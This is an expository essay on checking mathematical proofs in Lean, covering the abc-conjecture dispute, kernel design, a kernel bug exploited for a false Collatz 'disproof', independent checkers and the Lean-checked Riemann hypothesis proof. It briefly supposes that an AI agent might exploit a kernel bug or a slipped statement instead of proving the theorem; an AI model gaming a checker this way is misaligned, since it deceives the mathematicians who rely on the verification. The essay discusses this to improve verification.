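Mochizuki's readers had an even harder task, because the four papers he released in August 2012 relied on a large body of his earlier work and a great deal of new terminology. The papers set out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he said proved the abc conjecture.

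The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. If the conjecture is true, then for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have c > d^(1+ε). For example, 5 + 27 = 32 gives d = 5 × 3 × 2 = 30, so c is larger than d but smaller than d^1.02.

Many experts could not tell which parts of Mochizuki's papers they needed to check. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that someone has proved a theorem only once they can readily convince other mathematicians, and that the author is responsible for convincing them. Mochizuki's colleagues in Kyoto gave seminars and wrote surveys, and international workshops took place from 2015 onward, but most outside experts remained unconvinced.

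The overall strategy is easier to explain than the papers. Each triple gives an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − a)(x + b), and a number h that roughly measures how large the triple is. Suppose someone could show, for some whole number N of at least 2, that

Nh ≤ h + C,

where C is a comparatively small error term. Subtracting h from both sides and dividing by N − 1 gives h ≤ C/(N − 1). If the distinct primes in the triple control C well enough, this bound leads to the abc conjecture.

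The hard part is showing that Nh and h are nearly equal. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and links them through multiplication alone, matching the Nth power of a number in one copy with the number itself in the other. Taking powers preserves multiplication, since (xy)^N = x^N y^N, but not addition. For example, 3² + 4² is 25, while (3 + 4)² is 49. Mochizuki therefore labels the copies to keep them apart. He claims that what they share is still enough to reconstruct the information needed to compare the sizes, with only a small loss of accuracy. Theorem 3.11 in the third paper describes the reconstruction, and Corollary 3.12 states the inequality that should follow from it.

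In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then published a report arguing that the proof breaks down between the theorem and the corollary, and that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy". Their argument uses six copies of the real number line, which represent sizes at different points in the proof. They found two routes through these copies that should agree but do not, because one leaves sizes unchanged and the other multiplies them by the average of the squares 1², 2², ..., ((ℓ − 1)/2)², where ℓ is a prime chosen at the start. If ℓ is 11, this is the average of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which is 11. Making the routes agree requires allowing an error factor of about ℓ², which leaves the inequality too weak to prove the abc conjecture.

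### One disputed step

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had equated objects that his theory must keep distinct. He agreed that working in a single number system leads to the contradiction, but denied that his argument does this. In 2021 he wrote another 65 pages about the criticism, in which he called his critics the "redundant copies school" without naming them, as the blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* noted. Ivan Fesenko, one of Mochizuki's supporters, argued that sceptics had not spent the necessary two years studying the theory. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, wondered why Fesenko did not offer a clear technical refutation instead.

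The dispute had narrowed to a few pages, which the two sides read differently. Project LANA (2026), a group trying to verify the theory in Lean, compared the two readings in an interim report. Scholze and Stix looked for a consistent way to compare sizes on opposite sides of the link. As LANA understands Mochizuki, the corollary compares two calculations of the same size on one side. LANA agreed with Scholze and Stix that their two routes conflict, but concluded that this does not by itself refute the argument Mochizuki intended.

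LANA nevertheless found a problem at almost the same place. The ordinary calculation and Mochizuki's reconstruction each give a map from one copy of the real line to another. The map from the reconstruction depends on a choice, and the proof needs some choice that makes the two maps equal. Mochizuki describes the two calculations as "tautologically equivalent", but LANA has not found a full proof of this in his papers or been able to supply one. If someone proved it, LANA believes the corollary and the abc conjecture would follow.

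Part of the trouble is the word "linked". Mochizuki says that the output of his construction is linked to its input. The obvious reading is that the two are isomorphic, meaning that there is a correspondence between them that preserves their structure. But any two objects of this type are isomorphic, so the statement, read this way, is true of every pair and cannot support the conclusion. LANA asks for a more precise definition. Without one, whether a reader accepts the step can depend on whether they believe Mochizuki means something stronger.

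Leading experts continued to regard the proof as incomplete after the four papers appeared in 2021 in *PRIMS*, a journal of Mochizuki's own institute. In 2023 Nobuo Kawakami, who also helps to fund LANA, announced a prize of one million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in the theory. Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that the criticism is wrong, but that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete and Joshi's own work repairs it. Woit (2025) reports in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that Mochizuki and Scholze both reject Joshi's position, and that the experts Woit consulted doubted that Joshi had a proof.

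### Taking the dispute to Lean

A successful formal proof of the abc conjecture would end the main dispute, even if people still argued about how closely it followed Mochizuki. A failed attempt would leave the dispute open because, as the mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out in a comment on Woit's post, Mochizuki could always blame Lean or the people doing the formalization. No proof assistant can show that a text lacks the ideas for a proof. Only a formal disproof of the abc conjecture would refute Mochizuki's claim to have proved it, and Chow did not think anyone believed that such a disproof exists.

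Chow also saw no sign that Mochizuki's side considered formalization worthwhile. Mochizuki later discussed Lean in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), and his group began to write code. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he values Lean mainly as a way to record the theory's logic so precisely that others cannot misread it. He considers that logic simple, so he does not expect to learn from Lean whether the theory is correct. He divides the work into five stages, beginning with the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. In April 2026 his group was early in the first stage, and he thought the code too bare to release.

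LANA began preparing in autumn 2023. Its five core members include Lean experts and Hoshi, who had taken part in the 2018 discussions. The group spent much of 2025 trying to turn the disputed passage into statements precise enough to formalize, and in February 2026 it agreed on where the argument was missing. Core member Adam Topaz then wrote a Lean outline of the reasoning up to that point, and Mochizuki's group wrote code meant to complete it. LANA welcomed the code but found that it still contained many black boxes, meaning parts assumed without proof. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from an assumption, but this helps little when people disagree about the assumption.

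For IUT, someone has to write down the disputed step before anyone can check it, and Mochizuki may reject any version that fails. Flyspeck did not face this obstacle, because Hales could specify what he meant by each step. In July 2026, ZEN University announced in *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* that the project was still suspending judgment. The team did not know whether it had found a gap in the mathematics or in its own understanding. Many members thought the original paper contained no proof that anyone could formalize, but the group did not fully agree.

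## How can a small program check a proof nobody has read?

Once someone has written out every step of a proof, a fairly small program can check it without understanding the mathematics. This is how the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis one day after its release, although nobody had read it through. Lean could not settle the dispute over the abc conjecture because nobody had written the disputed step in a form it could check.

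### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and pieces of text. A term is an expression that has a type, so 7 is a term of the whole-number type. Lean treats statements as types too. The terms of a statement are its proofs, so we prove a statement by constructing a term of that type. One statement, called False, stands for a contradiction and should have no terms.

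LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that A → B means "A implies B" and is also the type of functions that turn a term of A into a term of B. A proof of the implication is therefore a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B.

Suppose A is "n is divisible by 4" and B is "n is even". We have a proof h of A → B and a proof a of A, and we want to prove B. Applying the function h to a gives the term h a. In Lean this looks as follows:

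`theorem apply_it (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) (a : A) : B := h a`

The brackets list what we already have (Prop is the type of all statements). The B before the sign := is the statement to prove, and h a is the proof. The kernel then goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the type of h, which is A → B. This is a function type, so h can take an input.
2. It looks up the type of a, which is A.
3. It compares the type of a with the input type of h. Both are A.
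4. It assigns the output type of h, which is B, to the term h a.
5. It compares this type with the statement of the theorem, which is also B, and accepts the proof.

If we replaced a with a proof of some other statement C, the comparison in step 3 would fail and the kernel would reject the proof. The procedure doesn't depend on what "divisible" means.

Statements about all numbers work similarly. A proof of "for every n, n² + n is even" is a function that takes a number and returns a proof that the statement holds for that number. Applying it to 7 gives a proof that 56 is even. A long proof is a large term made of smaller ones, and the kernel applies a fixed set of rules until it has checked the whole term.

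The comparison in step 3 can take more work than it does here, because people can write the same type in different ways. The kernel may have to replace names with their definitions and do arithmetic, for example to confirm that a proof about 2 + 2 is also a proof about 4. Some proofs require the kernel to do long calculations of this kind.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Hardly anyone writes such terms by hand. Mathematicians use tactics, small programs that build the terms for them, and AI systems now write formal proofs of millions of lines. These programs don't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty term they build. In *Lean*, notes on a lecture at MIT, Subramanian (2026) describes the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms".

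Factoring is a simpler example of the same division of labour. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but checking that 83 and 97 do so takes one multiplication, whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess.

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* contrasts Lean's approach with that of LCF, a 1970s proof assistant whose design HOL Light and Isabelle follow. In these systems, a program can obtain a theorem only by calling one of a few trusted functions, each of which applies a rule of logic. The system does not need to keep the proof afterwards. Lean stores the complete proof term, which takes far more memory but lets anyone recheck the proof with a checker written by somebody else.

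### What an axiom audit reveals

In Lean, an axiom is a term that someone declares to exist without constructing it, and anyone can add one. A file could declare a term of the type RiemannHypothesis and then "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by naming that term. The kernel would accept this, because the conclusion does follow from the axiom. People who judge a formal proof therefore ask Lean to list every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three that are standard and harmless:

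- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other.
- `Quot.sound`: if we choose to treat related objects as one, as when 1:00 and 13:00 count as the same position on a clock, the results are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one term, we can pick one, even if we have no method for constructing it.

Together these imply that every statement is either true or false, which most mathematicians take for granted.

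Any other name on the list needs an explanation. `sorryAx` means the proof is unfinished somewhere, since Lean users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. `Lean.trustCompiler` means part of the proof is a calculation that ran as an ordinary compiled program, outside the kernel. Newer versions of Lean add a separate axiom for each such calculation. Anything else is an axiom somebody added. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute was willing to accept an axiom that isolates an important earlier result if that result is too hard to verify in Lean, but he warned that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

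An audit does not show everything that a proof assumes. If someone adds an extra condition to the theorem's statement, the theorem becomes weaker but uses no new axiom. Axiom found this to be a practical concern with its agents. To catch the extra condition, someone has to compare the statement with the intended one.

The three axioms and the kernel's rules could in principle contradict each other. Logicians have addressed this by translating Lean's logic into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Werner that translates in both directions between set theory and a logic closely related to Lean's, and Mario Carneiro later covered Lean itself. The set theory needs an extra assumption, that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" infinite sizes, which are too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. If either Lean's logic or this extended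 set theory contains a contradiction, so does the other.

Two systems can be related in this way and still prove different theorems. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which is about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers, so if it has a correct Lean proof, it also has a proof in the extended set theory.

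Lean's logic is also strong without its axioms. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) assumes only that every statement is true or false and proves within Lean's type theory that ZF, the standard set theory without the axiom of choice, is consistent. Gödel showed that ZF cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Anyone who relies on Lean therefore assumes somewhat more than ZF.

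### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A kernel is a program written by people, and it can have bugs even if its logic is consistent. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that used such a bug to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if we take any positive whole number n, replace it with n/2 if it is even or 3n + 1 if it is odd, and keep going, we always reach 1. The proof contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, someone could have used the same bug to prove anything.

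*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains the cause. The bug concerned inductive types, which we define by listing the ways to build their terms. A whole number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another whole number. We can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This type is nested, because its definition uses "tree" inside another inductive type, the list.

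The kernel handles a nested type by generating a simpler auxiliary type. Types can have parameters, as "list of trees" has the parameter "tree". If a parameter did not appear in any of the parts used to build terms, the auxiliary type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. Someone could therefore put a meaningless expression there and then derive False. The part of Lean that processes users' input would normally have caught the expression, but the false proof contained code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

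Some people suggested restricting code of this kind. De Moura thought this was misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject every bad definition, wherever it comes from.

Kumar's repository also passed a second checker, a week-old version of nanoda, which is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda did check the spot that the official kernel skipped, so it should have caught the false proof, but it had an unrelated bug. It failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression, and the false proof had an expression of that kind in that spot. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it had been fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

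The case shows why two checkers offer less protection against a deliberate attack than against accidents. An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger bugs in two separately written programs, but someone who knows of a bug in each can write a proof that exploits both. Current versions of both programs would have rejected this proof.

### Do second checkers help?

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic by Isabelle developer Lawrence Paulson, questions Lean's whole design. Set theory and simpler kinds of type theory assume very little, and people can construct inductive types and recursive functions from those few assumptions. The construction is laborious, but a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction, because it happens outside the kernel. Lean builds this machinery into its kernel. Paulson also considered stored proofs a waste of memory, and he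 knew of no case where an independent checker had found a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He did not claim that Isabelle was free of such bugs, and he recommended HOL Light or HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness.

Within days, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and they found several more mistakes. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. Experts had gone looking for these bugs rather than finding them in a proof someone had relied on, so we can't tell from them how often a second checker saves a real result. But they do show that a separately written checker can reject what the official kernel accepts.

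Paulson's first point is harder to answer. A kernel that does more has more places for bugs. The Lean project has since begun to simplify the rules that a checker must implement.

According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean had very few of these bugs for years, but they became urgent in 2026. AI models had become very good at finding bugs just as they were starting to write very long proofs. An AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a theorem, though Breitner had not yet seen one try this without being asked.

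Lean's developers made it easier to use several checkers on the same proof. A tool exports the proof as a plain data file, which another program can read without running any of the author's code. The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and one version of its downloadable test suite contained 140 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones. Breitner reports that the Arena covered 36 checkers by December 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, added to Lean in October, that exports a project and rechecks it, using four extra kernels at its strictest setting.

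### Checkers that carry a proof of their own soundness

Using more checkers makes a shared bug less likely but cannot rule it out. A mathematical proof that a checker is sound would be better. Carneiro has worked for several years on such a proof for *Lean4Lean*, a checker written in Lean so that people can prove theorems about it in Lean. In the summer of 2026 the proof did not yet cover inductive types. Lean4Lean's code for these types had the same bug as the official kernel because it followed the kernel's code closely. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

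Breitner first tried a more modest checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory. Such a justification shows that a particular proof is sound without proving anything about the checker in general. This worked for a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Breitner then supervised Claude, Anthropic's AI, as it wrote con-leche, a checker with a general proof.

The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and its terms as members of those sets. If con-leche accepts that a term has a certain type, the set for that type contains the term's interpretation. False corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, provided that the set theory behind the interpretation is consistent. This guarantee covers programming mistakes in the checker as well as flaws in Lean's logic. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor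 threads.

The argument is slightly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. If that kernel had another bug, it could have accepted a faulty proof. But the faulty proof would have had to trigger that bug, and con-leche is a separate program, so a false theorem would still have to pass its check too.

A compiler translates con-leche's source code into machine instructions, and a compiler bug could change what the checker does. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's method. This second checker, con-ron, depends on a different compiler, and the two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

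### Comparing the theorem with an agreed statement

A checker can only confirm that a file proves the theorem it contains. The file's author controls how that theorem looks on screen and can change what familiar symbols mean. Compiling a Lean file also runs code in it, and that code could alter other files on the computer. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. As a precaution, it treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

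Even the check marks in Lean's editor can be wrong. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in a low-level function for cutting up text, which failed at extremely large positions. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used the bug to make Lean's editor show a nonsensical few-line proof as checked. The bug was in the software that runs Lean programs, not in the kernel's logic, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

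Lean's *Comparator* is a program that guards against these tricks. The person judging the proof writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement with "sorry" in place of a proof. The proof's author supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox that limits what the code can reach, and exports the result. It then compares everything the statement depends on in the two files, which would reveal an altered definition of "prime", for example. Finally, it checks the list of axioms and runs the exported proof through the kernel, and through nanoda or other checkers if the user wishes.

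Comparator gives weaker protection if the challenge leaves a definition for the author to fill in. Suppose the author must supply a statement X and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when X does. Whoever set the challenge hopes the author will choose "true" or "false" for X, but the author can define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. A person or another program has to check such answers.

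### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 45% came with Lean code. Some people would assume that any paper with such code must be correct, while others would say that the July bug had made Lean's approval nearly worthless. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, rejected both views on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard listed questions to ask whenever someone says that a computer has checked a proof, especially if AI wrote the code:

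1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the stated theorem?
4. Does the proof avoid relying on a bug in Lean's kernel?

For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet answered all four, although Buzzard had no reason to expect that any of them would fail.

Outsiders have to take a proof on trust if only its authors can compile it, and compiling can be a serious obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

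### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, or modules, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

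Alpöge used the formal statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under this statement, any input where the Riemann zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, leaving aside the inputs −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the input 1. Because the statement was older than the proof, nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Alpöge proved four further theorems, including the corresponding statement for a wider class of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

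Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code on the day of the release and published the outcome of every check in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All the modules compiled without errors. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, so no one had tampered with the definitions behind the statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the code within a day and obtained the same exported proof.

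To check whether the code proved the right theorem, community members wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in the challenge file. The axiom audit found that the five main theorems depend only on the axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

The possibility of a kernel bug took the most work. The exported proof is a file of about 61.6 gigabytes, and Sutherland ran several checkers on it or on the compiled modules. By late evening, Universal Time, on 20 November the results were as follows:

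| Checker | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, on each module | Accepted all 175,187 | About an hour and a half after compiling finished |
| Nanoda, on the export | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, newest version, on the export | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Lean4Lean, on each module | Accepted all 175,187 | Five modules needed a higher step limit |
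| Con-leche and con-ron, as released with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | No support for one type in the proof |
| Lean4Lean, as released with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not run | Could not read the older core library |
| Official kernel, on the export | Still running | Uses only one thread |

None of the checkers rejected the proof, which they would have done on reaching a step that breaks a rule. The released versions of con-leche and con-ron declined it because it contained a kind of inductive type they did not yet handle. A term of such a type can include a function that returns further terms of the same type, as in a tree with infinitely many branches at one node. Stopping is the safe choice because a checker that skipped the type could miss an error. The newest con-leche supports such types and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (individual definitions and theorems) in the export.

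The timeouts in Lean4Lean had a different cause. Five modules required long calculations, and the checker stopped at its default step limit. Sutherland raised the limit and all five passed. Raising it does not weaken the check, because the program only carries out more steps under the same rules. The Lean4Lean released with Lean 4.36.0 failed before it reached the proof, because Alpöge had used Lean 4.33.1 and the two versions have different core libraries.

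That older version also had the text bug that Trail of Bits had found, so the check marks in the editor would have been weak evidence on their own. The bug could not have affected the results from Nanoda, which does not run on Lean's software, or from con-leche, which is built with a version of Lean that has the fix.

The official kernel had accepted the export by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities also listed con-ron and several checkers written in other programming languages as having checked it. At the University of Waterloo, Rubinstein ran separate checks from the published files, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All the modules compiled and passed the official kernel, and nanoda found no errors in the declarations behind the five theorems. Rubinstein also searched the source files for anything that could bring in an unproved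 assumption, and posted the scripts so others could repeat the work. A much shorter version of the proof followed on 25 November.

On the day Alpöge released the proof, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in ordinary mathematical prose. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Alpöge's proof was much longer, but it was the one that strangers could check conclusively in a day.

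Checking proofs this long is near the limit of current tools. Sutherland advised anyone repeating the comparison to have about 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura knows of one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He says the present way of exporting and rechecking whole projects does not scale to that size. Checkers will need to store proofs more compactly and recheck only what has changed.

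### What people still have to trust

Nobody has to trust Alpöge, Claude or the program that exported the proof to believe that the code proves Mathlib's statement. If that program had garbled the file, the checkers would have run on the garbled version and could have accepted it only if it was still a valid proof. The export of the challenge matters more, because an error there could make everyone compare the proof with the wrong statement.

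The checkers could still share a flaw. They implement the same logic, and Lean4Lean copies much of the official kernel's design. Claude also helped find the proof, wrote con-leche and con-ron's parent code under Breitner's supervision, and ran Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks through the programming tool Claude Code. Evidence from these sources alone might not satisfy a reasonable sceptic, but people wrote the official kernel and nanoda, and dozens of people built the proof on their own machines. To produce a false result, an error would have had to get past all of these and con-leche's soundness proof.

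The checkers depend on compilers, operating systems and processors, any of which can fail. Running different programs on many machines makes it very unlikely that such failures would all lead to the same wrong answer. Con-leche's proof reduces Lean's logic to a set theory that could itself be inconsistent, though then much more than the Riemann hypothesis would be in doubt. People still have to judge whether Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and the definitions it uses, match what mathematicians mean.

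## How do mathematicians know the computer checked the right statement?

Buzzard's first question about a formal proof was whether its statement matches the informal one. The post on Xena gives the example of a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem has the right statement, which adds the conditions 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c. Asher (2026) reproduces that statement in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*

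A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false. A false statement has no proof, and anyone who tried to prove it would soon find out why, so the mistake would do little harm.

### Mistakes that a kernel cannot catch

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number n from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of it in Lean. The conjecture requires primes p and q with p + q = n, but the misleading version requires only that p + q − n = 0. The natural numbers include no negatives, so in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Therefore 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the misleading condition for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards.

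Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement is true, but the statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Trying the number 20 alone exposes the problem. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 and 3 add up to only one of them, the number 6.

Careful experts can make such mistakes. The Riemann zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value at every input. Mathlib's zeta function therefore has a "junk value" there, which follows from how the function is defined and has no mathematical meaning. According to *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), the first version of the formal Riemann hypothesis, unlike the one Alpöge proved, did not exclude the input 1. If the junk value had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and a few lines of Lean would have "disproved" the hypothesis. The value later turned out to be about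 −0.98, so the first version would have been harmless by luck. The paper warns that an AI could exploit such slips.

### How much there is to read

To find out what Alpöge proved, a reader needs only two of the proof's 175,187 files and the Mathlib definitions they use, not all 17 million lines of Lean. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that these two files contain the whole claim. One defines four statements about the wider class of functions. The other proves these four and Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining files.

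Other statements need much more reading, because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that somebody submitted to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection. The statement alone, without a proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups states that every such group is cyclic of prime order, alternating, of Lie type or sporadic. That fits in a few lines, but a formal statement must also define the four terms. In 2019 a small team including Hales wrote a formal statement without a proof, which van Doorn (2019) presented in *A Formal Abstract of the Classification of Finite Simple Groups*. Its definition of "Lie type" uses a structure with 14 components, and the 26 sporadic groups need their own constructions.

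Axiom's statement comes from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines from that library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions. One person could read those lines, but not the project's 43.1 million. But as of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

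### Papers whose Lean code proves something else

Sometimes the code does not contain the main theorem. In OpenAI's October 2026 release, 290 theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them (13%), the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem.

One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code corresponds to Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not to the full conjecture. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture. The pseudonymous mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for another paper in the release, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same gap.

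OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company released the papers with whatever code it had, before some formalizations were complete. The gaps therefore aren't evidence that the 38 theorems are false, but they do leave the theorems without support from Lean. The unchecked papers may also contain errors, since a sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

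A missing theorem is fairly easy to notice once someone looks, but smaller differences take more work to find. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that many of OpenAI's papers differ from their formal versions "in subtle or significant ways".

### A shared library, and statements fixed in advance

If experts review a definition once and everyone uses it, people who read later theorems don't have to check it again. Mathlib provides such definitions for a large part of mathematics. Using the definitions in proofs also tests them. Van Doorn observed that people who write formal proofs spend much of their time getting the definitions exactly right, because a bad definition makes the proofs harder. The 2019 statement of the classification came without any proofs, so its definitions weren't tested this way.

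They knew the risk. One of their definitions concerned the Leech lattice, a regular arrangement of points in 24 dimensions from which mathematicians construct several sporadic groups. They listed conditions that only this lattice satisfies and had Lean pick an object that meets them. Without the condition that rules out very short vectors, several lattices would have qualified, and nobody could have said which one Lean had picked. One condition too many might have ruled out every lattice. Lean normally requires a proof that such a lattice exists, which would have been impossible to give, but here an axiom replaced every missing proof, so Lean would have accepted the definition anyway.

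Proving a theorem does not by itself produce definitions that others will use. After Math Inc. formalized the sphere-packing theorem in 8 dimensions, the mathematicians who had started that project tried to clean up the AI-generated code. Avigad and colleagues report that these mathematicians found it easier to throw the code away and write their own, with help from AI. They argue that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it, and want a large, high-quality library. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes another attempt at a shared library, with 16 million lines covering a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Each declaration has a tag that links it to the original text, so a reviewer can find the relevant passage, but someone still has to compare the two.

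It also helps to agree on the statement before anyone has a proof they could adjust it to fit, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Experts still have to review the statement, because an early one can be wrong, as the first formal version of that hypothesis could have been.

It also matters who wrote the statement used for comparison. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) reports that 911 definitions and theorems passed Comparator, the program that matches a proof against an agreed statement. The challenge and the solution both imported the same version of Höhn's own library. As Höhn points out, the result therefore shows that the theorems agree with that library. An independent author might have specified the groups differently.

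### Testing a definition

Mathematicians can test a definition by proving in Lean that it has the properties they expect. Dirichlet's theorem provided one test for the zeta function. It says that if a and n have no common factor, the sequence a, a + n, a + 2n, ... contains infinitely many primes. The statement does not mention zeta or L-functions, but the usual proof relies on them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* reports a formal proof of the theorem that uses the same library of definitions. If those definitions had been badly wrong, the proof would probably have failed.

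Höhn defined 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight infinite families of simple groups in Lean, and tested the definitions by proving that each group is simple and has the right number of elements. For example, he defined the Mathieu group M₂₄ as the set of all symmetries of a certain error-correcting code, then proved that it is simple and has 244,823,040 elements.

These two facts are enough to identify M₂₄. By the classification, the number of elements determines a finite simple group, with two kinds of exception. An alternating group and a group of Lie type both have 20,160 elements, and two infinite families contain pairs of different groups of equal size. Counting classes of involutions distinguishes the groups in these cases, where two involutions t and u belong to the same class if u = gtg⁻¹ for some g in the group. The alternating group with 20,160 elements has two classes, and the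 other group of that size has one. So anyone who doubts a definition of a finite simple group can check it by proving that the group is simple, counting its elements and, if necessary, counting these classes.

Testing the classification's definitions with a consequence of the classification is somewhat circular, but the test relies only on the theorem that group theorists already accept on other grounds, not on Axiom's formal version of it. The larger problem is that Höhn's catalogue still lacked 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster, in September 2026.

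### Comparing independent formalizations

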